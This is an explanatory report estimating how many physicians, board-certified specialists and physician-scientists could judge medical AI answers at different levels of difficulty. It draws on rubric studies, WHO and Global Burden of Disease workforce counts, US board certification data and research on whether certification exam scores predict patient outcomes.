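# How many doctors can judge advanced medical AI: physicians, specialists and physician-scientists counted

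## What judging a medical answer involves

Medical AI systems answer health questions, suggest diagnoses or propose treatments. Most recent ones are large language models (LLMs), which reply to questions in free text. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT.

Developers train and test medical AI systems partly using doctors' judgements. A judge is someone whose assessment decides whether a system's answer counts as right, wrong or better than another. How many doctors can do this depends on the answer. Nearly any working doctor can check advice about a sore throat, but very few can tell whether a newly found gene variant explains a child's illness.

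### Why developers need doctors

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a result by comparing a number with the answer key or running the code's tests. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training medical models, points out that many open-ended medical questions have no comparably easy check. An answer may be partly right, leave out something important, or contain one unsafe claim among several sound ones.

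The usual substitute is a rubric, a written list of criteria, with points, for grading an answer. Even a short rubric involves medical choices. With three criteria, for example, answer A might meet two and get the third dangerously wrong, while answer B meets one and omits the other two. Counting the criteria met gives A two thirds and B one third. Zhu and colleagues instead give +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, so both answers average one third. Only someone who knows medicine can judge which rule is better, because that depends on how much harm the error would do.

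Evaluating medical AI relies on doctors' judgement at four points. First, doctors write reference answers as a standard for comparison. OpenAI had physicians reply to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared those replies with the output of OpenAI's models. Over 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated the newest model above the physicians. This is a company's test of its own product, but it suggests that a doctor's written answer is an imperfect standard, and that doctors can recognise a better answer than a colleague wrote.

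Doctors also compare answers and write or correct rubrics. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 7,034 health questions from real users, each with two AI answers, and had three doctors vote independently on which answer was better. The three votes were unanimous for 55.2% of the pairs, so any two doctors agreed about 70% of the time. The doctors' votes matched those of the original lay users slightly less often, in 60 to 64% of cases, and that difference is the reason for paying doctors. An LLM then drafted a rubric for each question, one doctor corrected it, and a second doctor audited the corrections. A rubric passed only when both doctors accepted it, and about three quarters passed in the first round. The 111 doctors spent 632 hours in all, at $24 an hour. They averaged under five and a half minutes per question for three votes, a revision and an audit, so they can't have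 given each judgment much thought.

Some developers match judges to questions by specialty. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, a 2026 evaluation, practising US physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty on accuracy, usefulness, sourcing, ease of checking and completeness.

The remaining job is to check automated graders, which are used because training can require too many verdicts for doctors to give themselves. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on 5,166 questions, with eight answers and about eleven criteria per question, and three passes through the set. That makes roughly 1.4 million verdicts. At a minute each, they would take one doctor working 2,000 hours a year more than eleven years. An LLM gives the verdicts instead, and doctors test whether its grades resemble theirs.

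Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement between LLM graders and experts in many of those that checked, with wide variation between tasks. LLM graders may also favour the first answer in a pair, or the longer one. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, measured agreement on a set of difficult diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric. Physicians matched one another's scores on 67% of answers. Google's Gemini matched the physicians' scores on 68%, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 30% and Anthropic's Claude on 28%. A much smaller model, trained on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task, agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another on three of five tasks.

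A few doctors can therefore provide the scores used to train an automated grader. Eleven physicians gave all 9,217 scores in the dataset that Buckley and colleagues assembled from seven studies. A grader trained on such scores also learns the panel's habits, possibly including its leniency, so whoever picks the physicians sets the standard for everything the grader marks. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, recommends keeping physicians as the main reference and validating an automated grader separately on each criterion, since a grader that is reliable on completeness may be unreliable on safety. Physicians also agree with each other less on some criteria than on others. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), their chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 on whether evidence matched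 and from 0.48 to 0.69 on whether an answer applied it properly.

### The ladder of medical training

Doctors learn to judge medical answers in stages. The training times below are for the United States, where most of the published counts come from. *The Road to Becoming a Doctor*, by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), gives seven to 15 years for all of physician training.

| Step | Typical length | What it adds to the ability to judge |
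|---|---|---|
| Medical degree (MD or DO) | 4 years | The science and vocabulary needed to follow an answer |
| Licence | A national examination in parts, and at least 1 year of supervised work after the degree | A tested minimum across the whole of medicine |
| Residency | 3 to 7 years | Repeated decisions in one specialty, under senior doctors who correct them |
| Board certification | Examination after residency | An outside test of specialty knowledge |
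| Subspecialty fellowship | Usually 1 to 3 years | Enough rare cases to recognise the next one |
| Research training | 7 to 8 years for a combined MD-PhD, or research years during or after fellowship | Practice in testing claims that nobody has settled |

US doctors must have a licence to practise, but board certification is voluntary. FSMB's *About Physician Licensure*, from the Federation of State Medical Boards, says a US licence covers the "general, undifferentiated practice of medicine". A psychiatrist and a kidney specialist may hold the same licence, so a licence alone is little guide to which answers its holder can judge. ABMS's *Requirements for Board Certification*, from the American Board of Medical Specialties, lists the later steps in order: degree, residency, licence and specialty examination, then further training and assessment for a subspecialty.

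Residency takes three years in paediatrics and seven in neurosurgery, according to the ABMS (2025) specialty requirements. Clinical genetics takes a general internship year and two more. Medical biochemical genetics, which deals with inherited metabolic disease, adds one year and is open to doctors certified in clinical genetics or by another ABMS board, according to the ABMS (2025) subspecialty requirements. A paediatrician therefore needs at least seven years after college, including medical school, and a biochemical geneticist at least eight.

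Research training is hard to place on the ladder because many doctors do it before they have a specialty. AAMC's *Is an MD-PhD Right for Me?* lists four routes to becoming a physician-scientist: research during fellowship after an MD, a PhD after an MD, an MD after a PhD, and both degrees together. It adds that graduates' research may have little to do with the field they practise in. Brass and Akabas, in *The national MD-PhD program outcomes study* (2019), found that the average time to complete the combined degrees rose from 6.69 years for 1975–1984 graduates to 8.25 years for 2005–2014 graduates. Residency follows, and AAMC says most physician-scientists then combine subspecialty training with postdoctoral research. The definition of "physician-scientist" is disputed.

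### Three levels of question

The levels differ in what establishes the correct answer. For a routine clinical question, a guideline or standard practice establishes it. A difficult diagnosis is one that most doctors outside the relevant specialty get wrong, but a reference standard such as a biopsy, a genetic test or an expert panel can confirm the correct answer. Research-grade medical reasoning concerns questions that medicine has not settled, such as a disease mechanism, a trial design or a new hypothesis, so nothing yet establishes the answer.

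One patient can raise all three. Suppose a two-year-old boy comes to hospital drowsy and hard to rouse after a day of vomiting. His blood ammonia is high, and the doctors suspect an inherited metabolic disease, in which a faulty gene disrupts one of the body's chemical reactions.

One question is which fluids the child should have tonight. Emergency protocols for this situation call for stopping protein and giving sugar and salts into a vein, so that his body stops breaking down its own protein and making more ammonia. Judging this routine answer requires the protocol and enough clinical practice to see whether it fits the child. A paediatrician has both, and many other active physicians could judge it with the protocol open in front of them. They would still need some clinical judgement, because a large sugar load is harmful in a few rare metabolic defects.

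The patient's high ammonia could have one of several inherited causes, or a cause that is not inherited, such as liver failure. Measuring amino acids in his blood and certain acids in his urine narrows the list. Suppose these tests point to a deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that helps turn ammonia into urea, and a liver sample confirms it. Almost any doctor who has that result can mark "OTC deficiency" right and "viral encephalitis" wrong, but it takes a specialist to judge the reasoning, or to judge the answer before the result comes back. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult real cases, found on one control set that AI systems picked the right option every time, but only 57% of their answers passed a check of the process behind the choice. It describes expert judgements on individual hard cases as apparently the scarcest data for improving such systems.

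Suppose sequencing finds a variant that nobody has reported, in a stretch of DNA that may control how much OTC the boy's liver makes. Asked how to test whether the variant causes the disease, an AI system proposes measuring the enzyme in his skin cells. The plan sounds sensible and would work for some metabolic enzymes, but skin cells do not make useful amounts of OTC, so the experiment would be uninformative. A better proposal might put the altered DNA into liver-like cells, compare it with the normal version, and look for the variant in affected and healthy relatives. Judging this research-grade reasoning without an answer key requires knowing what researchers have already established, what result would count against the hypothesis, and how each experiment can mislead.

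### Two questions on the boundary

Some questions are hard to classify. Suppose a pregnant woman on dialysis needs a drug to prevent blood clots, and no guideline covers the combination. Warfarin crosses the placenta and can harm the fetus. Low-molecular-weight heparin, the common choice in pregnancy, leaves the body mainly through the kidneys and can build up when they fail. The question does not ask for a diagnosis, and without a guideline it has no routine answer, so strictly it counts as research-grade.

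That classification would assign it the wrong judges, though. Specialists can assess whether a proposed drug and dose are defensible given what is known about each condition, and a panel of them can serve as the reference standard. In terms of the supply of judges, that question belongs with difficult diagnoses. The question of which drug gives women like her the best results is research-grade, because no trial has settled it. Even the first question may need two specialists, one in maternal-fetal medicine and one in nephrology, the kidney specialty. Training after college takes about eleven years for maternal-fetal medicine (medical school, four years of obstetrics and gynaecology, and three of fellowship) and about nine for nephrology. On paper, qualifying in both would take sixteen years.

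The other hard example is a treatment that regulators approved on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as the level of a substance in the blood that stands in for an outcome patients care about, like survival. Whether the drug is approved for a given disease, and at what dose, is a routine question that a judge can look up. Whether it lengthens life is a research-grade question until a trial measures survival, because a drug can improve the surrogate and leave survival unchanged or worse. An AI answer that reads "approved, therefore it will help him live longer" makes one claim at each level, and a judge with only the drug label would probably accept both. Levels apply to individual claims, so a single paragraph may need more than one kind of judge.

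### Stock and flow

A count of doctors can be a stock, the number of people in a group now, or a flow, the number who enter it each year. The two are easy to confuse. AAMC's figure of 167,000 resident physicians is a stock, though residents are still in training. Its estimate that 600 students enter MD-PhD programmes each year, about 3% of all medical school entrants, is a flow.

In a steady state, the number of people in a programme is roughly the number who enter each year multiplied by the years they stay. Six hundred entrants a year who each take eight years would mean about 4,800 students at any time, before allowing for those who drop out. The same arithmetic works for careers, but only if we know how long people keep doing the job in question.

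Brass and Akabas counted 10,591 graduates of 80 MD-PhD programmes over 50 years, but some had retired or died, so this total is neither the number working now nor the number who graduate each year. They estimated that 24% of those past training were in private practice, where most reported doing no research. Training new judges also takes a long time. A student who starts an MD-PhD in 2026 and takes eight years over it, then does three years of residency and three of fellowship, will be ready to judge research-grade answers in about 2040.

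## How many physicians there are

About 15 million doctors were working worldwide in 2023, roughly one million of them in the United States. These totals are the upper limit on how many doctors could judge even routine medical AI answers. The world total has two main sources. The World Health Organization (WHO) collects official counts from governments. The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, coordinated by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, combines those counts with surveys and censuses in a statistical model.

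### How WHO counts doctors

WHO collects health workforce figures through a system called the National Health Workforce Accounts. Each participating government appoints a focal point, usually a director in the health ministry, who gathers the figures from other ministries and the private sector and enters them on an online platform every year. WHO sometimes adds data from other official channels, such as a joint questionnaire with the OECD and Eurostat, and asks the focal point to review them. According to *Health and care workforce* (2024), a WHO report to its Executive Board, 179 of the 194 member states had a focal point in 2024, and 166 had reported data in the previous three years. If a country has no figure from the past five years, WHO estimates one from comparable neighbours, using the method in *Indicator 3.c.1* (2023), its technical notes for the United Nations indicator on health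 workers.

The count of physicians follows the International Standard Classification of Occupations. Its "medical doctors" category combines generalists (code 2211), specialists (2212) and doctors whom the data don't identify as either (221). It excludes dentists, who have their own code, and clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients in many African countries without a full medical degree.

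A larger problem is that countries do not all count the same people. WHO notes that a national figure may include only practising doctors or everyone on the medical register, depending on the source. Suppose a country has 10,000 registered doctors, of whom 1,200 have retired or left medicine, 600 have emigrated, and 500 are medical managers who see no patients. It then has 8,200 active doctors, 7,700 of whom treat patients. The country could send WHO any of these three figures, and it would appear under "medical doctors". The world total may count the 600 emigrants twice if they have also registered in their new country.

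Other errors make the count too low. WHO's data are more complete for public health services than for private, military, charitable and faith-based ones, and many registers are out of date. Nobody can tell from the world total alone whether the retired doctors on some registers outnumber the private-sector doctors missing elsewhere.

The accounts gave 12.7 million medical doctors among 65.1 million health workers in 2020. The estimate for all health workers has since passed 70 million, of whom 52 million are doctors, nurses, midwives, dentists or pharmacists, five occupations that the United Nations tracks together. The number of workers in these occupations per person grew by 26% between 2013 and 2023, although WHO says growth has slowed. That figure is a poor guide to the growth in doctors, because nurses outnumber them by more than two to one. WHO's *National health workforce accounts*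 (2026), based on the 2025 data release, follows the trends back to 2006 and analyses ageing among health workers, which affects how long the current workforce will last.

### The Global Burden of Disease estimate

*Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (Knight, Bienhoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the world had 15.1 million doctors in 2023 (95% uncertainty interval 13.1 to 18.2 million), or 18.8 per 10,000 people. That is 8.7 million more than its estimate for 1990. China contributed much of the increase, as its density rose from 13.2 to 31.7 doctors per 10,000 people.

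The researchers used 5,882 figures, each for one country in one year. About two thirds came from administrative records, mainly WHO's accounts and Eurostat. Most of the rest came from surveys in which people report whether they work and in what occupation. These surveys count people as doctors only if they are working for pay or temporarily away from a paid job, so they leave out retired doctors still on a register. Knight and colleagues used the surveys and censuses to correct for bias in the administrative figures.

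The model then estimates each country's density in three stages. First, a regression predicts it from the country's level of development, its health spending per person and the share of its workers in professional jobs. The second stage smooths the differences between those predictions and the data. The last stage combines the smoothed prediction with the country's own data, giving less weight to noisy figures, and produces 250 plausible values for each country and year. Their average is the published estimate, and the middle 95% form the interval.

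Where data are scarce or conflicting, the interval is wide. India's estimated density is 10.5 doctors per 10,000 people, with an interval from 6.1 to 18.0. In a population of about 1.43 billion, that is 0.9 to 2.6 million doctors, a range wider than the whole US physician workforce.

An earlier GBD estimate, quoted in Health Systems Facts' *health system personnel*, put the number of physicians worldwide at 12.8 million in 2019, with an interval of 9.7 to 16.6 million. The 2023 figure is 2.3 million higher. At the average pace since 1990, about 260,000 a year, the world would have gained only about one million doctors in those four years. Growth may have sped up, but part of the difference is probably due to the newer study adding 1,459 country-years of data and changing how it corrects administrative records. The newer study's own series from 1990 is therefore a safer guide to the trend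 than a comparison of the two estimates.

WHO's figure of 12.7 million physicians for 2020 and GBD's 12.8 million for 2019 are only partly independent, because WHO's accounts are a main input to the GBD model. Where the two differ, it is mainly because WHO publishes what governments report, with gaps filled from neighbours, while GBD tries to estimate how many people are working as doctors in every country in the same year. GBD's definition suits this report better, since a retired doctor on a register is unlikely to be available as a judge. WHO's figures are better for finding out what a particular government officially reports.

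### Where doctors work and where they are missing

Doctors are very unevenly spread across regions. The table gives Knight and colleagues' estimates for 2023. Each region's shortage is relative to a threshold of 23.8 doctors per 10,000 people.

| Region | Doctors per 10,000 people (95% interval) | Countries short of doctors | Doctors missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 36.5 (34.1–39.4) | 2 | about 200 |
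| Central and eastern Europe, central Asia | 31.6 (28.3–36.1) | 5 | 13,400 |
| Southeast Asia, east Asia and Oceania | 23.9 (18.2–31.8) | 28 | 1.09 million |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 23.1 (20.3–26.6) | 19 | 204,000 |
| North Africa and Middle East | 14.5 (12.7–17.5) | 16 | 639,000 |
| South Asia | 10.0 (6.6–15.7) | 5 | 2.62 million |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.9 (2.2–4.5) | 46 | 2.53 million |
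| World | 18.8 (16.3–22.5) | 121 | 7.09 million |

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 350,000 doctors, or about 2% of the world's total, for some 1.2 billion people. China has about 4.5 million, or roughly 30%. The gaps between individual countries are larger than those between regions. Cuba has 96.6 doctors per 10,000 people, and Chad has 0.6.

GBD also groups countries by a development index. The most developed group has 33.7 doctors per 10,000 people, the next three have 26.6, 23.7 and 9.1, and the least developed has 3.8. WHO groups countries by income and counts the five occupations together. It found one such worker for every 64 people in high-income countries and one for every 621 in low-income countries. The gap between the top and bottom groups is about ninefold in GBD's figures and tenfold in WHO's.

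Knight and colleagues derived the threshold of 23.8 by comparing each country's density of doctors with its score on an index of health coverage. The index runs to 100 and combines 23 indicators of whether people receive effective care. They fitted a curve to the best scores that countries reach at each density, and the curve passes a score of 80 at 23.8 doctors per 10,000 people. A country's shortage is the threshold minus its density, multiplied by its population. India is 13.3 doctors per 10,000 below the threshold and has 1.43 billion people, so its shortage is about 1.9 million doctors.

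The world shortage of 7.1 million doctors (interval 6.6 to 7.5 million) is larger than the world average suggests. If doctors were spread evenly, the world would need only about 4 million more to reach 23.8 per 10,000. The other 3 million arise because surplus doctors in one country do not treat patients in another. The total also seems to leave out countries that already score above 80. South Korea, with 21.1 doctors per 10,000, would be about 14,000 short of that density, yet the shortage for all high-income countries is only about 200.

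The estimated shortage of doctors depends heavily on the threshold. The 2019 GBD estimate used a threshold of 20.7 doctors per 10,000 people and put the shortage at 6.4 million. The 2023 estimate found more doctors but a larger shortage, partly because the threshold had risen. Knight and colleagues describe their thresholds as minimum levels and warn against adding up the shortages for different occupations, because a country with many nurses may manage with fewer doctors. WHO, which compares countries with median staffing levels, estimates a shortage of 14.7 million health workers of all kinds in 2023 and projects 11.1 million for 2030. WHO says part of the fall from 15.4 million in 2020 may be due to better data, which would have picked up existing workers who were previously uncounted.

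Judging AI answers takes doctors away from patients, but so far it has taken little time. The 111 doctors who worked on *ClinAlign* spent 632 hours in total, less than four months' work for one full-time doctor. A thousand projects of that size would take the equivalent of about 316 doctors working full-time for a year, out of 15.1 million. The lost time would be more noticeable if developers recruited in places with few doctors. Chad has roughly 1,100, so a panel of 111 would involve one in ten of them. At the *ClinAlign* workload, each would give up less than a day, which a health system can manage once. Regular work would be harder to manage, particularly if it paid better than the local hospital.

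### Counting doctors in the United States

GBD estimates that the United States has 29.9 doctors per 10,000 people, with an interval of 25.8 to 35.6. In a population of about 335 million, that is about one million doctors, with an interval of roughly 0.86 to 1.2 million. A count used in research on physician-scientists gives 937,035 active physicians in 2020, which is within that range. The US density is above the GBD threshold, so the model shows no national shortage, but a national average does not show whether patients in a rural county can find a doctor.

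US counts of licensed and active physicians differ because they start from different records. The Federation of State Medical Boards counts physicians who hold licences, while the AAMC counts those who are professionally active. A retired surgeon, or a doctor who has left medicine to run a company, belongs only in the Federation's count if they keep their licence. A first-year resident may belong only in the AAMC's count, because she works as a doctor but does not yet have a full licence. Counts based on licences also have to remove duplicates, since one doctor can be licensed in several states.

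Whether a count includes residents makes the most difference to the total. The AAMC counts 167,000 residents, about a sixth of the US total, so two careful counts could differ by that much if only one included them. Whether to include residents as judges depends on the question. A paediatric resident in the last year of training can check most routine answers about children, but one in the first month often can't.

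### What a headcount leaves out

Developers can't work out from these totals how many doctors could judge a particular answer. WHO's total combines generalists and specialists, and the GBD estimates aren't broken down by specialty, which Knight and colleagues list as future work. A total of fifteen million doctors could include 100 or 10,000 experts in inherited metabolic disease. The GBD figures also don't separate full-time from part-time work or give doctors' ages, so they are little help in estimating how many hours doctors could spare or how many will soon retire.

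A count shows even less about skill. Our World in Data's *Medical doctors per 1,000 people* warns that differences in the definition and training of medical staff limit comparisons between countries, and that doctors tend to cluster in cities. Doctors' skill also depends on the conditions they treat. Norway has 51.5 doctors per 10,000 people and Niger 0.9, but a doctor in Niger has probably treated far more children with malaria. Doctors in the region with the fewest doctors have the most relevant experience for judging an AI answer about a feverish child in a village without a laboratory.

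Language narrows the pool further, because a doctor judging advice written in Hausa or Bengali needs to read the language well enough to notice an ambiguous warning. Neither WHO nor GBD records the languages doctors speak. Guidelines also vary between countries, so a doctor who reads the language may still mark an answer wrong because it follows another country's practice.

Physician counts also leave out research experience. A physician who spends four days a week running a laboratory counts as one doctor, the same as a colleague who has never designed a study. In a labour force survey, she might give her occupation as "professor" and not be counted as a doctor.

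## What board certification counts and certifies

In the United States, board certification is the best record of which doctors trained in which specialty. ABMS, the umbrella organisation for 24 specialty boards, publishes the number of certificate holders every year, and anyone can check whether a particular doctor holds a certificate. A developer who needs specialists to judge AI answers would probably start with these records.

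### Who the boards count

On 30 June 2025, ABMS (2025) counted 1,025,104 diplomates, or people who hold a board certificate. Its boards certify in 38 specialties and 89 subspecialties. Internal medicine is by far the largest board, with 271,213 diplomates. Together with paediatrics (119,989) and family medicine (106,055), it accounts for nearly half of the total. The two smallest boards are medical genetics (2,890) and colon and rectal surgery (2,839).

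The numbers fall quickly as the certificates get narrower.

| Certificate | Field | Active holders, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | Adult medicine in general | 227,842 |
| Nephrology (internal medicine) | Kidney disease in adults | 12,351 |
| Maternal-fetal medicine | High-risk pregnancy | 3,122 |
| Clinical genetics and genomics | Inherited disease | 1,603 |
| Paediatric rheumatology | Joint and immune disease in children | 564 |
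| Paediatric transplant hepatology | Children who need or have had a liver transplant | 167 |
| Medical biochemical genetics | Inherited metabolic disease | 159 |

Adding such counts together counts some doctors more than once. About 39,000 diplomates hold certificates from more than one board, so the 24 board totals add up to 1,065,017, roughly 40,000 above the true figure. The overlap can be proportionally much larger within a single board. ABIM's *Candidates Certified* (2025), from the American Board of Internal Medicine, lists 10,728 valid certificates in haematology and 16,267 in medical oncology. These add up to about 27,000 certificates, but 9,295 doctors hold both, so there are 17,700 specialists in blood disease and cancer.

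As of 30 June 2026, ABMS counted 1,020,705 diplomates, up from 868,952 in 2016 but 4,399 fewer than a year before. The total fell over that year even though ABMS boards awarded 36,206 new specialty certificates during 2025. Some of those went to people who already held one, but most probably went to newcomers, so tens of thousands of other people must have left the count because they died or their certificates lapsed.

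### Certificates and working specialists

An active certificate is one that remains valid, even if its holder no longer works. ABMS counts retired diplomates but excludes those it knows have died. In 2025, 151,429 diplomates, or 15% of the total, were 75 or older, and another 152,654 were between 65 and 74. Many doctors work past 65 and some past 75, but the certificate counts don't show how many.

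Many diplomates were probably not working doctors. ABMS had 923,132 diplomates in 2020, when the United States had 937,035 active physicians. If every diplomate had been active, fewer than 2% of active physicians would have lacked a certificate, which is implausible because certification is voluntary and most residents have yet to earn one.

Retired doctors stay in the count mainly because older certificates never expire. Boards switched at different times to certificates that holders must renew or maintain. Family medicine has required this since its first certificates in 1970, surgery since 1976, internal medicine since 1990, anaesthesiology since 2000 and pathology since 2006. A pathologist who certified in 2005, and may still be in their fifties, can therefore keep the certificate for life without another test. As a result, outdated certificates are more common in some specialties than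 in others.

Obstetrics and gynaecology switched to certificates that expire in 1986 and 1987. The American Board of Obstetrics and Gynecology's *2025 Diplomate Status* lists 52,502 diplomates, and nearly a quarter of them (12,401) hold certificates that don't expire. Doctors rarely finish residency before 30, so almost everyone in that group must now be about 70 or older. The board notes that some may no longer practise.

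Holders of newer certificates must take part in continuing certification, a programme of learning activities and periodic assessments. ABMS counted 796,162 participants in June 2026, or 78% of diplomates, up from 60% in 2016. The share will keep rising as holders of lifetime certificates die. Between June 2025 and June 2026, participants increased by about 24,000, while other diplomates decreased by about 28,000.

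Participation is better evidence of current knowledge than a certificate alone, so 796,162 is a safer starting point than one million for estimating the supply of specialist judges. But it isn't a count of working specialists, because it may include a hospital executive who keeps up a certificate without seeing patients and leave out a 68-year-old surgeon with a lifetime certificate who operates every week.

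Internal medicine shows how far the possible definitions diverge. ABIM's *Internal Medicine Diplomate Report 2026* (2026) gives three totals:

- 369,061 physicians have ever certified in internal medicine.
- 301,534 of them have an active medical licence, have not reported that they are retired, and have neither given up all their certificates nor been suspended from continuing certification. ABIM calls this group its diplomates, which is a broader use of the word than that of ABMS.
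- 231,267 of those have a valid internal medicine certificate, including about 49,000 with lifetime certificates.

About 25,600 people in the second group have let all their ABIM certificates lapse, but they are licensed and some presumably still treat patients. Others have let their general certificate lapse because they specialised. Of the 16,724 doctors with a valid certificate in medical oncology, ABIM found that only 10,548 also had a valid one in internal medicine. A developer who required the general certificate would exclude more than 6,000 of these cancer specialists.

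Some subspecialty certificates lapse far more often than others. By June 2025 ABIM had issued 11,374 certificates in geriatric medicine, of which 4,734 were still valid. In medical oncology, 16,267 of 21,413 were valid. A doctor who stops renewing a geriatrics certificate may go on treating older patients as a general internist, so the gap doesn't mean that about 6,600 doctors have lost the skill.

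Some diplomates are not physicians. The radiology board also certifies medical physicists, who calculate radiation doses and check imaging equipment. They hold about 6,600 active certificates, mostly in radiation therapy. A medical physicist could judge an AI system's radiation plan better than most doctors, but couldn't judge whether the patient should have radiation.

Not all diplomates live in the United States. ABMS has addresses in Canada or other countries for about 14,000 of them, and no known location for another 26,800.

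### Medical genetics, certificate by certificate

Medical genetics is small enough to count certificate by certificate. The American Board of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ABMGG, 2026) publishes the number of certificates it has issued since 1982, and ABMS publishes the number still active. The table leaves a gap for the 2025 examination because ABMS's June 2025 counts don't seem to include the people who passed it. For example, ABMS lists 263 active certificates in laboratory genetics, but the board had issued 264 by 2023 and added 95 in 2025.

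| Certificate | Issued 1982–2023 | Active, June 2025 | Issued in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical genetics and genomics (physicians) | 1,965 | 1,603 | 102 |
| Clinical molecular genetics and genomics | 867 | 645 | discontinued |
| Clinical cytogenetics and genomics | 833 | 686 | discontinued |
| Clinical biochemical genetics | 389 | 314 | 12 |
| Laboratory genetics and genomics | 264 | 263 | 95 |
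| PhD medical genetics | 155 | 120 | discontinued |
| Clinical biochemical/molecular genetics | 49 | 45 | discontinued |
| Medical biochemical genetics (subspecialty) | 167 | 159 | 30 |

The board has 2,890 active diplomates, but not all of them are doctors who see patients with genetic disease. Only the first certificate is specifically for physicians who diagnose and treat such patients, and 1,603 people held it. Most of the other certificates are for people who run genetic tests and interpret the results, many of whom have a PhD instead of a medical degree. They can judge whether an AI system has read a DNA sequence correctly, and may do it better than a clinician, but deciding whether a child's symptoms fit a genetic variant is a different skill.

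The board has issued 4,731 specialty certificates to 3,664 people, so many of them hold more than one. It holds examinations every other year, so the 102 new clinical geneticists of 2025 amount to about 51 a year. There are 1,521 certified clinical geneticists with US addresses, or about one for every 220,000 people in the country.

Medical biochemical genetics covers diseases such as OTC deficiency, the boy's illness in the earlier example. The board has issued 197 certificates in this subspecialty since the first in 2009. Adding the 30 issued in 2025 to the 159 that were active that June gives 189 holders, or fewer if any certificates have lapsed since. How many holders see patients every week is unknown, because some will have moved into drug companies, laboratories or administration.

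A panel as large as *ClinAlign*'s, which had 111 doctors, would need well over half of the certificate holders. The holders are also scattered, with ABMS recording ten in Pennsylvania, nine in Texas, six in New York and none in Nevada, New Mexico or Rhode Island in June 2025.

Somewhat more doctors probably know these diseases than hold the certificate. Some were treating metabolic disease long before 2009 and may never have taken the new examination. Others may hold the older certificate in clinical biochemical genetics, which covers the laboratory side, and also treat patients. A developer who relied on the certificate would miss these doctors, but would be unlikely to find hundreds more by looking beyond it.

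### What the examinations test

According to ABIM, the first certification examination shows that a physician is ready for independent practice, and continuing certification shows that their knowledge and practice are up to date. ABIM's examinations are multiple-choice, and most questions describe a patient and ask for the single best diagnosis, test or treatment.

That format suits routine clinical questions and difficult diagnoses that have a confirmed answer. It cannot directly test research-grade reasoning, because examiners can't mark a question whose answer experts still dispute. Examiners can ask which drug the guidelines recommend for a patient with heart failure, but they can't ask whether a newly proposed mechanism for heart failure is right, or reward a candidate for designing a good experiment to find out.

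Nearly all candidates eventually pass. In 2025, 10,743 people took the internal medicine examination for the first time. First-time pass rates have been in the high eighties in recent years, but candidates have seven years to pass, and 99% of the latest group to reach that limit had done so. The equivalent figure for medical oncology was 98%. Most selection therefore happens through residency and fellowship, and the examination excludes very few doctors who complete them. Scores vary far more than pass or fail results suggest, but a developer can usually see only whether a doctor is certified.

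Continuing assessment is similarly lenient. Internists can take a long examination every ten years or answer 30 questions a quarter for five years, about 600 in all. In 2025, 98.7% of those subject to the requirement met it, and 506 lost their internal medicine certificates.

The obstetrics board comes closer to testing how doctors handle new evidence, because it asks diplomates to read selected articles and answer questions about them. Only 202 of about 40,000 diplomates with time-limited certificates fell below the required score in 2025. The exercise keeps doctors in touch with recent research, but the board chooses the articles and settles the answers in advance, whereas someone judging a trial proposed by an AI system has to look for flaws without knowing whether there are any.

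Examination scores may also be a poor measure of research ability. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, a review of studies on two parts of the US licensing examination, covers two studies of doctors training in blood disease and cancer. The doctors' licensing scores predicted their scores on later examinations. In the one study that looked at research output, licensing scores did not predict how many awards, abstracts or publications the doctors had during their fellowships. This is weak evidence about research ability, because a fellow's publications depend heavily on the supervisor and the time available, and a doctor can be good at spotting a bad study without having published much.

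### Examination scores and patient outcomes

If certification examinations measure useful knowledge, patients of higher-scoring doctors should do better. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) tested this on newly trained hospitalists, who care for patients in hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *High board exam scores linked to reduced patient deaths*, the data covered 6,898 hospitalists and 455,120 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019 by patients with Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

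ABIM's *Certification exam scores for new doctors are associated with fewer deaths* reports that patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine examination were 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. They were also 9% less likely to return to hospital within seven days of discharge. These are relative reductions. If three in every 100 patients died within a week, an 8% reduction would mean about one fewer death for every 400 patients.

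The researchers also examined milestone ratings, the marks that residency programmes give trainees for their clinical skills. These ratings, even those for medical knowledge, were not associated with either outcome. Supervisors' opinions of trainees therefore predicted patient outcomes less well than a standardised test did. This matters to developers, who often recruit judges based on recommendations.

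The study was observational, so high scorers may differ from low scorers in other ways, such as getting jobs in better hospitals, where any doctor's patients would do better. ABIM runs the examination, so it has an interest in the result, and some of its staff worked on the study.

A later study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* compared doctors within the same hospital, so differences between hospitals could not explain its results. It covered more than 4,000 internists who took ABIM's quarterly assessment and treated Medicare patients during more than 260,000 hospital stays. ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) reports that patients of the higher scorers were less likely to die or be readmitted. Some doctors within a hospital may still have received sicker patients, which could have affected the results.

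*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* estimated that 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying was due to the physician and 12% to the hospital. Whatever an examination measures about doctors can explain no more than that 5%, so an effect of 8% between the top and bottom quarters is about as much as one could expect.

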